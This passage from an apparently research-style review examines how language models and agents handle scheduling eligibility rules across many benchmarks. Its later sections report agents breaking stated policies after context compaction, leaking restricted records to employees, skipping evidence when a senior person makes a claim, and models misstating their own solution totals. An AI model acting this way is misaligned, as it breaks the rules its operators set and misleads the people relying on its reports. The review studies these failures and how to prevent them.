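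| Budget or capacity exceeded | Facility location, order fulfilment | 105 | The fixed costs of the open sites exceed the budget |
| Other | Various | 145 | |

The table counts breaches, not bad schedules, so one repeated misunderstanding can account for most of them. Project planning produced 1,412 breaches from 120 attempts, nearly 12 each, and most were tasks that were too short. A model that miscounts the periods in one task will probably miscount them in all. The prompt may also have caused some of the errors. If a three-period task starts in period 1, a planner could say that it ends in period 3 or at the start of period 4, and a model that picks the wrong convention gets every duration wrong. Gurobi's proof shows that the formal version of a problem has a solution, but not that the prose version conveys every convention the checker applies. Tso and colleagues attribute the errors to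 the models and don't test whether the prompt contributed.

Crew assignment is the domain closest to the subject of eligibility. The model decides how many hours each worker spends on each task, subject to qualification rules, coverage requirements and limits on how unevenly the work can fall. Only one of the 120 attempts was feasible. The domain's 1,346 breaches are of 38 kinds, and the two that Tso and colleagues name are too few hours on a task and unbalanced workloads. They don't report how many breaches involved an unqualified worker, so the results don't show whether language models can follow qualification rules. The share of crew schedules with no eligibility breach could be anywhere from 0.8%, the share that were feasible, to 100%.

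The breaches they do name might also stem from eligibility constraints. If a model gives the only qualified electrician's hours to a general task, it may leave the electrical task short, and the checker records undercoverage. A model could respect every qualification and still fail this way because it didn't plan around them.

Facility location, at the other end of the table, has a distance limit that acts as an eligibility rule. The language model chooses which sites to open and which site serves each customer, and no customer may go to a site beyond the maximum distance. The formal model sets x_ij to 0 for every customer i and site j that are too far apart, just as a solver does for an unqualified worker. The language models followed all the rules in 102 of 120 attempts, so at least 85% of their answers had no distance breaches. The share is probably higher, since most of the domain's 79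 breaches were of the budget.

The facility results are more encouraging about eligibility than the crew results, but the distance limit may have excluded very little. In the shortened sample prompt, the limit is 50 units, and both customers shown are about 4.5 units from the one site shown. GPT-5.2-pro got all 20 facility problems right, but a sample that small is consistent with a failure rate as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

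The invented bins matter for eligibility too, because a worker who doesn't exist isn't eligible for any job. All six models had to answer in a fixed structure with a field for the bin, but the structure evidently didn't limit that field to real bins. A format that lists the permitted names for each job would rule out such errors and also work as a mask, blocking real workers who are ineligible. A format that lists every employee for every job would stop the model from inventing people but still let it send Cho to the gas visit.

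### Adding rules step by step

The ten domains differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show why some are so much harder than others. *R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025) increases the difficulty in steps. Each problem is a project with tasks of fixed length, and the model only has to give each task a valid start time. In the first set, the only rules are that some tasks must finish before others start. The number of these ordering rules rises from 1 to 200, with ten problems at each level. The next set adds earliest starts, deadlines, periods when a resource is unavailable, and pairs of tasks that may not overlap. The last set presents the same structure as a data-centre move, in which crews shut down, unrack, transport, install and test each server rack.

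Nine models each answered once, without tools. The table gives the first level at which fewer than 70% of a model's schedules were feasible. The first column covers the version with five layers of tasks, in which every rule runs from an earlier layer to a later one.

| Model | Ordering rules only | All four kinds of rule | Data-centre move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Never | Never | 95 |
| o3 | Never | Never | 49 |
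| Grok 4 | Never | 40 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 199 | 50 | 50 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 25 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 39 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen3 | 22 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 1 | 1 |

When the only constraints are ordering rules, a short program can solve every problem by starting each task when its last prerequisite finishes. The best model, Grok 4, solved 98.1% of them. Its failure rate of about one in 50 is low for a language model but high for a task that simple code can do without error.

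Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on ordering alone, but their performance dropped sharply when the other rules were added. Jain and Wetter conclude that the difficulty lies in how the rules interact. For example, a task that waits for its prerequisite may run into a period when the forklift is unavailable, and moving it past that period may break a deadline. Tso and colleagues similarly describe crew assignment as a problem in which any single rule is easy to satisfy but the whole set is hard.

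The levels are a rough measure. A sample problem has 12 tasks, which make only 66 pairs, so problems with 200 ordering rules must have more tasks. The test therefore can't separate the effect of more rules from the effect of more tasks. The thresholds are also noisy. A model with a 90% chance of solving each problem would have about a 1% chance of solving six or fewer out of ten at any given level, and a 92% chance of doing so at least once in 200 levels.

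A hospital can't assume that the best model on an abstract benchmark will be the best at its own rosters. On a score from 0 to 1 that gives harder levels more weight, o3 led the abstract set with 0.931 but fell to 0.214 on the data-centre set, where the tasks involved server racks. Grok 4 rose from 0.183 to 0.483.

These results do not measure whether models respect eligibility constraints, because the models never choose who does the work. For example, the prompt specifies that unracking a server needs the data-centre crew and the forklift. The four kinds of breach recorded were tasks out of order, resources over capacity or unavailable, missed time limits and forbidden overlaps. Out-of-order tasks made up 38.5% to 93.7% of failures, depending on the model. Resource breaches, the only kind that concerns who or what does the work, made up at most 11.2% of any model's failures.

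### Naming the right machine

Liao and colleagues test something closer to eligibility, using 240 problems from manufacturing, construction, pharmaceuticals and cooking. Each problem describes five to ten tasks in ordinary prose. Each task is a series of steps, and each step needs a particular machine for a particular time. The model has to extract these details from the text and return a schedule in which no machine does two steps at once. A solver supplied the optimal schedules for comparison.

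The nine models rarely produced a feasible schedule. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini each did so for 32.5% of the problems with five tasks, the highest rate for any model at any problem size. With ten tasks, Gemini's rate was 17.5% and o4-mini's was 12.5%. Gemini got 57 of the 240 problems right overall. It carried out about 60–67% of the individual steps correctly, depending on the number of tasks, but errors in the other steps invalidated most of its schedules.

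The researchers checked the schedules at four levels to find where they failed. The first level covered whether every task was present, the second whether each task had all its steps, the third whether each step had the right machine and enough time, and the fourth whether steps were in order and machines were free. Only work that passed one level went on to the next. Weak models failed early, and one version of Qwen3 left out tasks in 78.7% of its schedules. At the third level, nearly every model's most common error was putting a step on the wrong machine.

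This is the closest any of these benchmarks comes to a separate count of eligibility breaches. Models often make such errors, even when the text names the machine. But each step here has exactly one permitted machine, so the model only has to copy it from the text, and the choice of machine can't lead to a dead end. When a rule permits several workers, a mistaken choice may still land on someone eligible, but an eligible choice may use up the person another job needs. The count also leaves out every task with a missing or invented step, so it isn't a rate for whole schedules.

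If copying is the main difficulty, separating reading from scheduling should help. Liao and colleagues tried this by giving the same model four prompts in sequence. The model lists the tasks, extracts each task's steps, machines and times, compares the extracted data with the original text, and then writes the schedule. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of feasible schedules rose from 20% to 40% on problems with five tasks and from 7.5% to 27.5% on those with ten. Without the comparison step, the rates were 30% and 15%. Even when the model worked from its own checked record of the rules, most of its schedules were infeasible.

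The researchers also paired the model with Google's solver, using two existing methods for turning text into solver code. On problems with five tasks, the methods reached 35% and 40%, no better than the four prompts. A solver can't fix the error when the model copies a machine wrongly, and in 45% of cases the model also wrote faulty code that needed correction. The solver's schedules were shorter, though, at about 2% longer than the optimum, compared with 8.5% for the four prompts.

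*Evaluating Large Language Models for Workload Mapping and Scheduling* (Sharma and Kunkel, 2025) tested 21 models on a true but tiny eligibility problem. Four computing tasks had to run on three machines. One task needed a graphics processor, which only machine A had, and another needed a solid-state drive, which only machine C had. The other two could run on any machine. The schedule also had to respect each machine's capacity, the order of the tasks and data transfer times between machines.

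All 21 models put every task on a machine that could run it, but only ten followed all the rules. The typical errors were wrong transfer times, tasks that started too early and slightly overloaded machines. This gap is the clearest sign in this literature that eligibility can be easier for language models than the rest of the problem. This is plausible because a model can check eligibility by reading one line about the task and one about the machine, while a start time depends on arithmetic over several earlier tasks.

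This is weak evidence, however. Of the 81 ways to put four tasks on three machines, nine satisfy the hardware rules, so even random placement would pass one time in nine. The researchers tested only one problem, and its two restricted tasks didn't compete for the same machine, so no placement could lead to a dead end. Even no violations in 21 independent answers would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 13%. The researchers graded the answers by hand as right, wrong or missing. Running the same prompt again often produced a different schedule.

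### The missing count

None of these studies reports the share of schedules with at least one ineligible assignment on problems where the model has real choices to make. Other recent benchmarks don't report it either. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026), where the best of 13 models reached 55.9% feasibility, counts violations per assignment for all hard constraints together. *Reasoning in a Combinatorial and Constrained World* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups 43 kinds of problem by the type of constraint that matters most, but the groups are comparison, counting, packing and graph constraints, and none is for eligibility.

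Nurse rostering is a natural place to look because skill rules are common there. In *ASTOR* (2026), language models made 15 attempts at writing nurse rosters directly, and a checker could evaluate only five of the results. Two of the five met every hard constraint. The other three broke rules on working time, consecutive working days, shift order, weekends, days off or the number of shifts. The breakdown lists only rules that at least one roster broke, and skills are not among them, so either the models made no skill errors in these five rosters or the problem had no skill rule.

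Counting eligibility breaches would take little work. The checker that Tso and colleagues wrote prints a message for each broken rule, and they plan to release their benchmark and evaluation tools. Someone could separate the crew assignment messages about unqualified workers from those about missing hours. The count should be reported with the number of eligible workers per task, because zero breaches would not show that a model follows eligibility rules if nearly every worker were qualified for nearly every task.

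All the models in these tests now have successors, so a current model may well score higher than these percentages. But a new model still writes one token at a time, and even one with a higher score can still write a forbidden name.

### What models report about their own schedules

Asking a model whether its schedule follows the rules is probably not a reliable substitute for a checker, because models sometimes misreport their own work. In tests by Tso and colleagues, models had to state the cost or profit of their solution, and a checker calculated the true value from the same answer. The two values differed in 150 of the 1,200 cases, or one in eight.

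| Model | Wrong totals out of 200 | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 22 | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24 | 10.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 | 9.4% |
| o4-mini | 26 | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 34 | 20.9% |

Some errors were much larger. In one case GPT-5.2-pro gave a correct assignment but stated a total 2.3 times the true one. Gemini sometimes mixed up percentages and decimals in investment problems, and its worst total was about 100,000 times too high. These are arithmetic and unit mistakes, with no evidence of deception, but they matter just as much when an agent decides by itself whether a schedule is good enough to enter in a live system.

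These figures concern totals, not rules. Nobody in these studies asked the models whether each assignment was eligible and then checked the replies, so the rate of false assurances about eligibility is unknown. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), in which workers judged how well language models do tasks from their own jobs, includes an example of what a false assurance can look like. The task was to write a weekend roster for a 150-room hotel, with at most 760 hours of labour, shifts of up to ten hours and 12 hours of rest between shifts. One answer claimed to meet the labour budget and the rest rules without showing any hours. A better answer listed every shift and rest gap so the reader could check them, and its hours did meet the requirements.

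A clear explanation does not guarantee that a schedule follows the rules. In the test by Sharma and Kunkel, 18 of the 21 models explained their schedules well, but only ten of the schedules followed all the rules. Some of the clearest explanations came with schedules that broke a rule.

It helps to ask the model for details that someone can check, such as hours, rest gaps and names. Eligibility details, however, have to come from the staff records. If the model writes "Cho (gas licence)" next to visit 1, the planner still has to look up Cho's row in the table, because the model wrote both the note and the assignment.

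## Effects of wording, problem size, reasoning and training

Language models have become much better at writing schedules directly. On 470 plainly worded scheduling problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced a feasible schedule 11.5% of the time. GPT-5.5, in a version dated seven weeks later, did so 84.0% of the time. If that pace continued, a planner might soon be able to paste in an eligibility table and trust the answer. That depends largely on what produced the gain, and on whether it holds when the wording changes or the problem gets larger.

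### Thirteen models on the same problems

These figures come from SCHEDBench. Sharma and Sharma collected 1,132 problems that operations researchers already use as tests, covering job shops, projects with limited resources, nurse rosters and university timetables. A program used fixed templates to turn each problem into prose. Two annotators checked 100 of the texts and found no errors of meaning. Each model answered each problem once, at temperature zero and without tools, and a checker tested the schedule against every hard constraint.

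The models received a plain and a varied version of each problem in the 470-problem subset. The varied version has a new setting, new names, reworded sentences and shuffled constraints, but the underlying problem is the same. The table gives the feasibility rates for eight of the 13 models.

| Model | Plain wording | Varied wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 52.1% | 37.2% |
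| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 38.7% | 32.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.3% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.1% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.5% | 9.6% |

On the full set, which uses only varied wording, GPT-5.5 reached 55.9% and the average model 15.2%.

There is a serious case for optimism. With varied wording, GPT-5.5 solved 257 of the 262 job-shop problems, including all 80 in the hardest group. With plain wording, it also solved all 80 nurse rosters from one of the two collections. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the failure rate on plain problems fell by a factor of 5.5, from 88.5% to 16.0%. Five more reductions by the same factor would bring it below one in 10,000. Eligibility failures are only some of these failures, so the eligibility failure rate can be no higher.

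With varied wording, the failure rate fell by a factor of only 2.4, and reaching one in 10,000 would take ten such reductions. The extrapolation is also based on a single pair of models, and some of the difference between them may come from their settings. Sharma and Sharma told the models to output only the schedule, with no explanation or reasoning, and left each model on its default settings. Reasoning models may still have drafted privately, while the others had to write the first line before working out the last. GPT-5.4 solved 39.6% of the varied versions when it wrote code for a solver, compared with 8.5% directly, so it evidently understood many of the problems it failed.

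GPT-5.5 is the newest model in the study, so the results describe models as of April 2026. Newer models, or the same models with longer reasoning, may do better.

### The same problem in different words

GPT-5.5 produced a net 106 fewer feasible schedules when the wording changed. Nearly all of the drop came from project scheduling, in which tasks share limited resources and some must finish before others start. Each task has one fixed length and resource need in single-mode projects, while in multi-mode projects the model also chooses among several ways to do each task.

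| Type of problem | Problems | Plain wording | Varied wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job shop | 100 | 98% | 98% |
| Project, single-mode | 100 | 82% | 20% |
| Project, multi-mode | 100 | 89% | 53% |
| Nurse rosters (NSPLib) | 80 | 100% | 91% |
| Nurse rosters (competition) | 69 | 65% | 64% |
| University timetables | 21 | 5% | 5% |

The wording of the templates may be one reason. In the project problems, some sentences name the earlier task first, while others start with the later task and state that it cannot begin until the earlier one has finished. A model that confuses the order will break a rule. The job-shop texts always list a job's steps in order, which leaves less room for this mistake.

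Sharma and Sharma also made the three changes one at a time to separate their effects. For each problem, they compared the violation rate (hard-constraint breaches per assignment) with the rate on the plain version. Any new text might shift this rate a little. To measure this noise, they generated three random versions of each change for 150 of the problems, such as three different shuffles of the constraints, and measured how much the violation rate differed between them. They counted a change as more than noise only if its median effect exceeded the median difference between random versions, with 95% confidence.

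Reordering the constraints had an effect clearly beyond noise for five models: Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4. For Llama 4 Maverick, it changed the violation rate on a typical problem by 0.116, or about one violation for every nine assignments. Replacing one shuffled order with another changed the rate by 0.075. New settings and names had no effect beyond noise for any model, and rewording had an effect beyond noise only for Llama 4 Maverick.

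A model can fail this test and still be sensitive to order. Claude Sonnet 4.6's violation rate typically differed by 0.053 between the plain order and a shuffled one, and by 0.064 between two shuffled orders, so the plain order had no special effect.

All five models that passed are among the six weakest on plain wording, and Sharma and Sharma note that sensitivity is lowest in the strongest models. However, a median change can be zero despite a large loss, as long as more than half of the problems don't change. GPT-5.5's median change was zero for both reordering and rewording, but it lost 106 schedules across about 23% of the problems. The medians therefore can't show which change, or combination of changes, caused that loss.

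The order in which visits are listed could affect whether a model finds a feasible schedule, for example if it goes down the list and gives each visit to the first eligible person who is still free. If the planner lists the three visits from the earlier example as 1, 2, 3, the model picks Ana, Ben and Cho, which is the only feasible schedule. Each of the other five orders leaves a visit with no eligible person free. Listing the jobs with the fewest eligible people first may help, although Sharma and Sharma did not test this.

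### How much of this concerns eligibility

Few of the 1,132 problems give a model the chance to make an ineligible assignment. Job-shop problems specify the machine for every step and the model returns only start times, so it can't choose the wrong machine. It also returns only start times for single-mode projects. In multi-mode projects, choosing an unlisted mode would be similar to choosing an ineligible machine, but the published rates combine all kinds of breach.

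In the nurse rosters, the model does choose who works each shift. Sixty-nine of them come from the competition described in *First International Nurse Rostering Competition 2010* (Haspeslagh, De Causmaecker and colleagues, 2010). It had only two hard constraints, that every required shift has a nurse and that no nurse works two shifts on the same day. Assigning a nurse who lacked the required skill only added a penalty. Haspeslagh and colleagues call their division into hard and soft constraints "rather arbitrary", and the second competition made the skill rule hard. SCHEDBench keeps the constraints of its sources, so a roster with an unqualified nurse on a shift probably still counts as feasible.

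The other 80 rosters cover 25 nurses for a week. Sharma and Sharma describe rules on staffing levels and consecutive shifts, and penalties for shifts that nurses dislike, but no skill requirements. GPT-5.5's 84% is therefore evidence about how it handles timing, staffing levels and shared resources, but almost no evidence about whether it respects qualifications.

The competition rosters may not measure ability well. Nine of the 13 models solved exactly 12 of the 18 medium-difficulty rosters, and 11 models solved none of the 18 hardest. Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.5 had the same overall rate of 63.8%, although GPT-5.5 was far ahead on most other types of problem. These results may depend more on some feature of the problems or the checker than on the models.

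### Larger problems and harder problems

In the full set, GPT-5.5 solved 57% of single-mode projects with 30 tasks, 23% of those with 60, and 4% of those with 90 or 120. If every task carried the same independent risk of an error, the 57% success rate would imply an error rate of about 1.9% per task, and success would fall to about 32% with 60 tasks and 15% with 90 or 120. The actual rates are lower, and for the largest projects they imply an error rate of about 3% per task. A planner who tests a model on a small department and assumes a constant error rate could therefore overestimate how well it will schedule a large one.

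The projects have no deadlines, so a short program can always produce a valid schedule by scheduling the tasks one after another, each after its prerequisites. The failures therefore don't happen because valid schedules are hard to find. But the models also had to make each project as short as possible, and a model that overlaps tasks to save time can easily exceed a resource limit.

Doing one job at a time is also always valid in a job shop, which may help explain GPT-5.5's high scores there. Across the plain problems it solved, its schedules were 4.3% worse than the best known at the median but 747% worse on average. A few must have been extremely poor, as schedules that run one job at a time can be. The study doesn't report the gaps by problem type, so the poor schedules may not be from job-shop problems.

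In Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, which covers 43 kinds of problem, the best models did well on small problems. The feasibility and quality of their solutions both fell as problems grew, even when the models used more tokens to reason. Models found it relatively easy to choose a set of items, but failed more often on graph problems and on objectives that depend on the worst single value, such as the longest route.

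A problem that is hard for a solver isn't necessarily hard for a language model. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, tested this with logical formulas instead of schedules. Each formula is a set of constraints on yes/no variables, and the model must decide whether any choice of values satisfies them all. Verma built two kinds of unsatisfiable formula with nearly the same number of constraints per variable. With about 60 variables, the solver Glucose ran into a median of 5,550 contradictions on one kind and 117 on the other.

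The language models did not consistently do worse on the formulas that were hard for the solver. Llama 3.3 recognised 18% of the solver-hard formulas and 38% of the solver-easy ones as unsatisfiable, and Mistral Large 3 recognised 30% and 47%. Llama 4 Maverick did better on the solver-hard formulas, with 53% against 22%. This evidence is weaker than the solver figures suggest, because the models worked on formulas with only 12 to 30 variables. With up to 24 variables, the solver ran into only about 3.5 times as many contradictions on the hard formulas as on the easy ones.

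Verma's second experiment, which uses pigeonhole formulas, is closer to staffing. Each formula requires fitting a group of pigeons into one fewer hole than there are pigeons, with at most one pigeon per hole. A manager faces the same problem when assigning four visits to three workers who can each do only one. Llama 3.3 correctly judged every formula impossible when Verma wrote it in the standard way. Its accuracy fell to 6.7% when Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the constraints without changing the logic. Llama 4 Maverick was wrong on nearly all of the formulas in both forms.

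Llama 3.3 may have recognised the layout of a famous puzzle without counting the holes. It also labelled 19% of satisfiable look-alikes impossible, compared with 2% of random formulas of the same size. Real staffing requests will rarely match a textbook layout, so a good score on standard puzzles is poor evidence that a model will detect when a firm has too few qualified people. The experiment used only five basic formulas and two models, both of which scored much lower than GPT-5.5 on SCHEDBench.

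The length of a model's reasoning also did not reliably follow the difficulty of the problem. Verma gave Nemotron 3 Ultra, a reasoning model, up to 16,384 tokens for each formula. Excluding answers that reached the limit, it used a median of 8,385 tokens on solver-hard formulas and 9,998 on solver-easy ones. It did worst on random unsatisfiable formulas that Glucose refuted with very little work. All 28 of its answers on these reached the token limit, and only one was right. With larger formulas and twice the token limit, its reasoning was typically longer on solver-hard formulas, but the difference was within chance. Long reasoning therefore does not guarantee that a model has checked the hard part of a schedule.

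### Training on answers that a program can check

A developer can also train a model to follow scheduling rules. Scheduling suits this well because a program can generate endless problems and check every answer. Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small three-billion-parameter model, this way. In one task, the model assigns candidates to roles one step at a time. Each role takes one person, and nobody may have two roles. The score rises with how well people fit their roles and falls when they conflict with each other.

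The researchers compared several kinds of reward. The simplest scores only the finished assignment. Another uses a solver after every step to compute the best final score still possible, so the model learns which steps damage the rest of the schedule. In the example with three visits, this reward could penalize giving visit 2 to Ana, which leads to a dead end. A third ranks the model's attempted steps against each other instead of using the size of the score.

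They tested the model on 256 new problems of each type, with eight attempts at each. Every problem took four steps.

| Training | Role assignment, feasible | Role assignment, best possible score | Knapsack, feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 1.2% | 12.2% |
| Reward for the finished answer | 75.6% | 9.0% | 24.3% |
| Solver score after each step | 76.5% | 7.6% | 26.9% |
| Solver score with ranking | 81.4% | 9.3% | 23.1% |

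Most of the gain in role assignment came from the simple reward, and the solver added only a few points. In the knapsack task, in which the model picks valuable items up to a weight limit, the best training reached only 26.9%. This may be because the model learns rules such as "one person per role" more easily than rules that need arithmetic. If so, eligibility rules should also be easier to learn, since they need no arithmetic. But even 81.4% over four steps means an error in about 5% of steps if each step has the same risk. At that rate, a nurse roster with hundreds of assignments would contain many errors.

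One of the other tasks does include eligibility, as the model must assign a task to an eligible worker at each step, within budgets and other hard constraints. In this comparison, Astorga and colleagues used it to test whether skills from role assignment carry over, without training the model on it. Training on role assignment raised the model's scores at all four difficulty levels, while training on mathematics or programming problems changed its scores little.

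For these scores, the model starts from a partial solution that a solver produced, and a step counts as correct if it is valid and the best possible result can still be reached. The scores don't measure how often the model picks an ineligible worker, or whether it can complete a whole schedule on its own.

A checker can also help a model search for good schedules without further training. Astorga and colleagues let another small model, Llama 3.2, propose many possible next steps and explore the promising ones. When a program discarded every step that broke a rule, an average of 72.8% of finished attempts across four tasks were feasible, compared with 16.4% without this check. Because the checker enforces the rules, the higher figure isn't evidence that the model follows them better by itself.

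Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, first trained a model to copy how specialised solvers construct solutions, then rewarded it for answers that were feasible and close to the best. Their seven-billion-parameter model had average optimality gaps of 1.03% to 8.20% across seven NP-hard problems. These gaps measure only solution quality, so a planner would still need to know how often the model's answers break each rule.

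### Filling in a roster in any order

An ordinary language model writes its final answer from start to finish and can't go back to change an earlier line. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems*, tried a diffusion language model, which starts with a blank answer, can fill in positions in any order, and can erase an entry and try again. In the example with three visits, a well-trained model would be most confident about visit 1, because only Ana can do it. If it always filled in its most confident entry next, it would assign Ana to visit 1, Ben to visit 2 and Cho to visit 3, regardless of the order in which the planner listed the visits.

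Jeon and colleagues use the model's mean confidence to decide when to go back. They take the probability of the most likely entry at each blank position and average these over all the blanks. If those probabilities are 0.99, 0.60 and 0.60 for the three visits, the mean confidence is 0.73. On logic puzzles, confidence was higher and steadier in successful attempts, and it often dropped after a wrong entry. They found the same pattern on nurse rosters.

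They also give a mathematical reason for using this signal. If the model's probability for a complete answer falls exponentially with the number of rules the answer breaks, high confidence means that a typical completion breaks few more rules than the best one still available. This doesn't rule out a dead end. Once Ana is on visit 2, every completion breaks a rule, but the model can still be confident in one that breaks as few as possible.

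Jeon and colleagues trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with eight billion parameters, on examples of each kind of problem. With their search method, 76.4% of its nurse rosters were feasible, more than with the model's usual way of filling in answers and more than ordinary language models of similar size achieved. The advantage was larger on a set of hard logic puzzles, where LLaDA solved 90.4% and Llama 3.1, an ordinary model of the same size, solved 36.6% even when a checker helped it revise its answers. LLaDA also beat GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the logic puzzles and on job-shop problems, but the researchers don't claim that it beat them on the rosters.

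The method looks well suited to eligibility because it can fill the most restricted jobs first, but these rosters don't test that. Their rules concern coverage, workload and shift timing, not skills. Like an ordinary language model, LLaDA can still write an ineligible name. Its confidence is not an independent check, because it comes from the same predictions that produce the entries.

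## Agents that schedule over many steps

When a model gives a schedule as a single answer, a planner can review it before anyone acts on it. An agent books people as it goes. It reads a staff record or a new request, calls a tool to assign someone, reads the result and chooses its next action, perhaps hundreds of times a week. Each booking takes effect immediately, so one mistake can send an unqualified worker to a customer before anyone reviews the assignment. The eligibility rule has to hold at every step, even if the planner states it only once, at the start.

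Jobs also arrive one at a time, so even a careful agent can run out of eligible workers. Suppose only Ana can do gas work, only Ben can repair lifts, and both can do electrical work. Whoever takes an electrical visit at 8:00 may be the one the next caller needs. The agent should then report that no eligible person is free. An agent that treats every request as a task to complete may instead send Cho, who is not eligible.

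### Rescheduling after a change

Sickness and cancellations force the agent to change bookings it has already made. Suppose the firm hires Dan, who can do only gas work, and keeps him on standby while Ana does the gas visit, Ben the electrical one and Cho the general one. Ben calls in sick before anyone has set off. Only Dan is free, and he is not eligible for Ben's visit. The firm can still staff all three visits if Dan takes the gas visit and Ana moves to the electrical one, but an agent that only looks for a free person to take Ben's visit will miss this.

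An agent can rebuild the whole plan or repair part of it. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) compared these strategies on travel itineraries disrupted by lost resources. Full replanning, in which a language model worked with the solver Z3, had the highest success rate when several disruptions occurred together. A planner that repaired only the affected parts did about as well on single disruptions and kept more of the original plan. Keeping the plan also matters in staffing, because people have already arranged their day around it. In the example, the best repair moves Ana and Dan but not Cho.

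Cao, Yuan and Liu (2026), in *DynaSchedBench*, tested agents in a simulated factory where jobs arrive and machines break down during the run. The simulator offers only valid actions, so the results don't show whether the agents would respect the constraints unaided. Ten models, many of them small or inexpensive versions, produced schedules that averaged 1.0% to 1.9% longer than the best schedule found for each of 70 problems. Among 24 simple dispatching rules, such as doing the shortest job first, the best averaged 1.1% longer and the median 1.9%. A firm that already filters out invalid choices may therefore gain little from using one of these models instead of a simple rule to choose among the rest.

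More information did not clearly help the agents. Their schedules were on average 0.65% longer than the best when they received a few summary statistics, and 1.66% longer when they also received detailed structural information. Cao and colleagues call this an "Observability Paradox", but a few bad runs could explain the gap. The standard error of the second figure is about one percentage point, and the medians were much closer, at 0.25% and 0.35%. A tool that let agents simulate their options tripled their token use without improving the schedules.

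### Rules that drop out of context

A model can consider only a limited amount of text, called its context, at each step. During a long run, tool results and old messages fill the context. The software around the model then compacts it, usually by having a model replace the older text with a short summary. The summary has to keep the current task going, so it can easily omit a rule that the planner stated on Monday and nobody has needed since.

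In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still follow a policy after their context is compacted. Each session began with a policy, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company or on purchases above $100, followed by routine tasks and then a request that would break the policy. A program checked the agent's final action. With the policy in full view, none of seven models broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of sessions, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In sessions that never stated the policy, the rate was 47%.

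The main cause of the violations was the missing rule rather than the length of the session. GLM-5.1 committed no violations with 5,900 tokens of uncompacted text. It broke the policy in 60% of sessions when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when he put the rule back. Three model judges reviewed 81 compacted sessions. There were no violations in the 18 sessions that kept the rule, but there were violations in 40% of the 63 that lost it.

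GLM-5.1 never broke the policy after compaction, but that covers only 27 sessions, which are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 11%. It did well mainly because its summaries kept the rules. In a separate test on five of the tasks, it broke the policy in one of 15 sessions when it worked from its own summary and in eight of 15 when it worked from DeepSeek's.

Compaction raised violations of organisation-specific rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a social security number, by only six. Eligibility combines general norms with facts specific to an organisation. A model may have learned in training that an unlicensed person shouldn't repair a boiler, but only the firm's records show that Cho is unlicensed.

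The 30% rate comes from severe compaction. When Chen shortened the summaries from 300 words to 15, the share that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. A long run may also go through many compactions. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, applied the compaction prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to 20 real agent configurations. The configurations kept 53% of their safety rules after one round and 10% after five. If every round had kept 53%, only 4% would have remained after five, so the rules that survived the first round were somewhat more likely to survive later ones.

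A simple remedy is to copy the rule back into the context after every compaction. In Chen's tests, this took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero, with a 95% upper bound of 1.4% in a larger run with five models. Putting the policy in the system message, which the software preserved, also prevented any increase in violations in a test with three models.

Software that protects rules automatically has to recognise them first. The system that Zerhoudi and colleagues built sorts each line by type, copies the rules unchanged and has a program check that every rule is still there. It kept 96% of them over five rounds. Words such as "never" and "must not" make a rule easy to spot, but a statement that a patient is allergic to penicillin contains neither. Eligibility tables consist almost entirely of such statements. For example, the entry "Cho: general visits" implies that Cho can't do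 gas work, but it doesn't mention gas.

Copying the whole table may be impractical for a hospital with 120 nurses. The planner can instead keep one short instruction to look up the person's record before each booking, but this works only if the agent does the lookup.

### Records that the agent doesn't check

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built simulated workplaces in which several agents in different roles share a task, and ran each workplace with ten models. In one workplace, an assistant acting for an employee asks a specialist in personnel, finance or security for information. The specialist can read the full record, but the employee is allowed to see only part of it. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs.

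The specialist had a tool that would have returned the employee's identity and permissions. Specialists used it in only six runs, always after reading the record, and only to ask business questions such as which fiscal year applied, never what the employee was allowed to see. The tool's description presented it as a way to ask the assistant a question, so the agents may not have known that it could check permissions. A firm that gives its agent an eligibility checker or a solver should state in the tool's description what it checks and when to call it, though the agent could still choose not to call it.

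In another workplace, a colleague blames a supplier for an outage that the firm caused itself, and a reviewer can read the logs before reporting. Reviewers opened no evidence in 42 of 480 runs and reached the wrong conclusion in all 42. When they opened some evidence, they were wrong 18.5% of the time. They skipped the evidence in 26 of 120 runs when the claim came from a vice president with power over their staffing and performance ratings, but in only three of 120 when it came from an intern. A scheduling agent could similarly book Cho without opening the record if a manager says she has passed her electrical exam.

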